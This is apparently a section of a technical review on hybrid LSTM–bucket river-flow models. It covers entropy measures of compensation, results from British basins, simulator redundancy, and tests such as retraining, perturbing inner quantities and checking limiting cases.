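### Measuring how much an LSTM compensates

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, looked for a measure that could. A perfect bucket model would need only constant parameters, so frequent changes are a sign that the LSTM is compensating. The team measured the amount of variation by its entropy,

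H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

where p(x) is the distribution of a value x over time. For a value spread evenly over a range of width w, H = log w, which is 0 for a range of 1 and −2.3 for a range of 0.1. Lower entropy means less variation, and negative numbers are normal.

They first tried the measure on artificial river flow from a single store:

outflow = storage^β / k

They set β to 1.2, k to 24 and a factor α on evapotranspiration to 0.8, and used rain and evapotranspiration records from five British basins to generate flow. They then trained a standalone LSTM and eight hybrids with different bucket models on this flow. All of them reproduced it almost perfectly, so the scores didn't show which structure was right.

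The parameters differed much more. With the true bucket model, the LSTM recovered all three values and kept them nearly constant. In another hybrid, which used the formula outflow = storage / k with an overflow for a full store, the LSTM raised k when the river was low and reduced it when the river was high. To imitate the true store with this formula, k has to equal 24 / storage^0.2, which falls from 15.1 at 10 mm of water to 9.6 at 100 mm. A hydrologist who saw k change this way could infer that the outflow formula had the wrong shape, so the named quantity did help with diagnosis in this case.

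A third hybrid had the true equations plus a needless fourth parameter, a minimum storage below which no water flows out. The LSTM set this minimum to zero and recovered the other three values. But the joint entropy of this hybrid's four parameters was lower than that of the true model's three, which would make the hybrid look like the better structure.

The extra parameter causes this because the entropies of independent quantities add. If each of three parameters stays within a hundredth of its allowed range, their joint entropy is 3 × (−4.6) = −13.8, and a fourth parameter that varies as little lowers it to −18.4. Adding a parameter that does nothing can therefore improve a model's score.

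Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states instead. These are the numbers it passes from one day to the next and uses to calculate the parameters. Each LSTM in the artificial test had ten hidden states, all between −1 and 1, so the number of bucket parameters no longer affected the comparison. The true model now had the lowest entropy, followed by the models that contained it as a special case.

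A structure makes the prediction task easier if its entropy is lower than that of the LSTM without a bucket model, and harder if its entropy is higher. The three structures that couldn't reproduce the true model all had higher entropy than the LSTM alone. The model with the highest entropy had two stores in a row, neither with the right outflow formula.

### The measure applied to real rivers

The team then applied the measure to 671 British basins, using the three bucket models from the earlier British study. Every LSTM had 64 hidden states.

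| Model | Median NSE | Median entropy of the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | 0.865 | −151.2 |
| NonSense hybrid | 0.801 | −128.2 |
| Realistic hybrid | 0.839 | −113.1 |
| One-bucket hybrid | 0.852 | −111.0 |

The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the basins, so by this measure the bucket models usually made prediction harder. The realistic hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 basins. Among the hybrids, the one with the implausible structure had the lowest median entropy, although the artificial tests had linked low entropy to a correct structure.

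Álvarez Chaves and colleagues explain this by how the LSTM changed the NonSense model in one basin. The LSTM kept the groundwater store almost level, so water passed through without the long delay the store is meant to cause. It also made the soil's capacity rise and fall with its water content. If the soil holds 80 mm and its capacity is 80 mm, another 10 mm of water spills out immediately, so the soil store has no effect. This left roughly a single bucket with a delay. The soil capacity averaged 83.5 mm in the hybrid, while the same bucket model without an LSTM had a fixed capacity of 398.6 mm. Reading either number as a property of the soil would be misleading.

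In the same basin, the LSTM in the realistic hybrid also bypassed a store, leaving the groundwater store unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow store. The predicted river flow looked almost the same as that of the realistic model without an LSTM, so comparing the two curves would not have revealed the change. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, conclude that it is "risky at best" to claim a model is interpretable because of its prescribed structure.

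Letting fewer parameters vary, as Feng and colleagues advise, did not lower the entropy. When only β could change daily in the realistic model, the score was slightly better than with fixed parameters but worse than when all eight could change, and the entropy was higher than in either the full hybrid or the LSTM alone. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues suggest that the LSTM had only one parameter through which to correct the whole model. The structure did resist compensation better in one respect, because the LSTM couldn't raise the score as far.

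### Limits of the entropy measure

Low entropy can mean that a structure is right or that the LSTM can easily bypass it, as the NonSense hybrid shows. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting the parameters and stores over time. Nearly constant parameters suggest that the LSTM is working within the structure, while a capacity that changes with the store's content shows that the LSTM is bypassing it.

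High entropy is ambiguous too. An anonymous referee objected that "entropy measures variability, not correctness", because noisy data or real changes in a basin can also require changing parameters. Álvarez Chaves (2025), in *Reply to RC2*, answered that a single value is hard to interpret, but that comparing a hybrid with the LSTM alone in the same basin is informative. This only partly answers the objection, because a hybrid that conserves water can compensate for rain the gauges missed only by adjusting its parameters. An LSTM alone does not have this constraint, so the hybrid's entropy may be high even if its structure is right.

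The values also depend on the size of the network, although Álvarez Chaves (2025), in *Reply to RC1*, reports that an earlier test of four models with five hidden states gave the same ranking. The range that the hidden states use matters as well. If all 64 hidden states varied over half their previous range and the weights that read them were twice as large, the predictions could stay nearly the same, but the entropy would fall by 64 × log 2, or about 44, more than the largest gap in the table. The artificial tests suggest that training doesn't usually produce such differences at random, but they used much smaller networks and data without noise.

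Entropy is also easiest to compare between models that predict equally well, which was true of the artificial models but not of the real ones. The NonSense hybrid has the lowest entropy among the hybrids but also the lowest score, so its LSTM may simply have corrected less.

The referee proposed a more direct test, which Álvarez Chaves left for future work. It would train an implausible model only on river flow, using artificial data with known soil moisture, snow and evapotranspiration, and check whether the model gets those three quantities right, which entropy does not measure.

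### Does the simulator add information?

Some hybrids feed a finished simulator's output to an LSTM as an extra input. Tacoronte, García-Valdecasas Ojeda and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid hydrological modeling with LSTM and physical simulators*, found that this improved river forecasts only modestly on average, mainly at low flows. To find out why, they trained a separate LSTM to reproduce the simulator's output from weather records alone. It did so almost perfectly, so the simulator's output added little that the forecasting network couldn't learn from the weather records.

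The gain depended on the type of basin. In humid and temperate basins, the LSTM reproduced the simulator well and the hybrid gained nothing. In dry basins, the simulator could add bias or noise. The hybrid gained consistently in one group of basins that had a transitional climate and stored a lot of water. A simulator may help there because the effect of water stored long ago is hard to learn from recent weather, though Tacoronte and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

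Álvarez Chaves and colleagues tried the same kind of hybrid in Britain, and none of their bucket models raised the scores above those of the LSTM alone. The output of the NonSense model reduced the entropy in almost 80% of the basins, so an input can be useful without being physically meaningful.

A simulator driven only by weather is a fixed function of the weather, so a flexible enough network should be able to imitate it. The redundancy test shows that this is also easy in practice, but it doesn't test whether the simulator's soil moisture is accurate. Even a redundant simulator can provide a named soil store, which a plain LSTM lacks.

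### Training the model again

Training the network several times from different random initial weights shows whether an inner quantity is stable. If soil capacity is 80 mm in one run and 400 mm in another, with equally good forecasts, the data and the training procedure don't determine it. Jakeman and colleagues recommend reporting how much the model's errors vary between runs, and the same runs can be used to measure how much the inner quantities vary.

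Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because similar networks can converge on the same solution even when others would fit equally well. Gikalo and colleagues point out, for example, that different splits of evapotranspiration can add up to the same total.

A more demanding version of the test fixes the inner quantity at a wrong value and retrains everything else. Loman and Baker did this with their decay rate, and Wang and colleagues did it with the rate at which their model loses energy. Wang and colleagues' fit was best at the true rate, so the learned energy hadn't absorbed the energy loss. Passing this test shows that the data determine the value within the given equations, but not that the equations are right.

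### Changing an inner quantity

Whether a model's output depends on its built-in physics has to be tested without retraining. A researcher changes an internal quantity in the trained model and checks whether the output responds as physics requires. In one kind of hybrid, a neural network receives the physical model's output along with the original inputs. Takeishi warns that such a network can fit the data by itself and leave the physical model unused. Changing a parameter of the physical model would then have no effect on the prediction.

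The test could also expose the bypassed soil store in the NonSense hybrid. Its LSTM calculates all the parameters before the bucket model runs, so it can't respond to a change in storage. If the soil store's capacity follows its content, adding 10 mm of water would send all 10 mm onwards at once, while a working store would hold some of it back.

Changing a physical constant, such as gravity, is a harder test. Wang and colleagues built in the way such a constant θ enters the equations:

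rate of change = θ × g(state) + h(state)

Training determines the functions g and h, and the same formula then applies to any new θ. The models responded correctly to values outside the training range, while networks of the same size without this structure did no better than chance. When the researchers changed a quantity for which they had not supplied a formula, such as the exponent in a power law, the errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than on familiar data. A model given the missing formula succeeded.

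One test is to change an input and check whether the model responds as the physics requires. The new value has to lie outside the training range, because even an opaque network can interpolate within it. A correct response doesn't validate the model's starting value, since a bucket model that starts with the wrong storage still responds correctly to added water.

### Known limiting cases

Some predictions can be checked against known physics without any measurements. A frictionless pendulum never stops, and a river without rain or melting snow shrinks. Wang and colleagues trained one model on systems with and without energy loss, identified only by a label. For particles in a ring, it learned a loss rate of 0.481 when the true rate was 0.5, and 0.000012 when the true rate was zero. Over 50,000 steps, the smaller rate would remove only about 0.6% of the energy.

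A test is useful only if the model could fail it. The one-way outlet can't create energy, so there is no point in checking whether it does, but it could easily have learned a false loss. Similarly, a hybrid river model can't create water in a drought, but it can make the river rise. Suppose a bucket holds 100 mm and releases 1/k of its water each day. If k is 20 days, 5 mm flows out on the first day, leaving 95 mm. If the LSTM then halves k to 10 days, 9.5 mm flows out on the second day. A hydrologist who sees the outflow rise without rain or snowmelt knows that the changes in k are compensating for something.

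Limiting cases outside the training data are the most informative, since training has already pushed the model to fit the ones inside. Passing them doesn't show that the model is right under ordinary conditions, because any positive value of k, even a wrong one, gives the right answer for an empty bucket.

### Tests and claims

Most of these tests bear on accuracy, dependence or diagnosis, because reading the equations is usually enough to check a name and a unit. It is not enough when a store is bypassed, because the store keeps its name but no longer does what the name implies. A dash means the test has little bearing on the claim.

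| Test | Naming | Accuracy | Dependence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering known values | – | Shows that the data could determine the value, if the equations are right | – | Can show whether a planted fault becomes visible |
| Comparing with measurements | – | Direct test, if a wrong model would fail | – | Can locate an error |
| Removing or falsifying the physics | – | Shows whether a match depends on the structure | – | Shows whether a wrong structure goes unnoticed |
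| Entropy, with plots of parameters and stores | Can show that a name no longer fits | – | Can reveal a bypassed store | Warns of compensation |
| Training again | – | Can refute, but not confirm | – | – |
| Fixing a wrong value and retraining | – | Shows whether the data determine the value | – | Reveals compensation |
| Changing an inner quantity | Can show that a name no longer fits | – | Direct test | – |
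| Limiting cases | – | Can refute | Tests extreme conditions | Can expose a fault |
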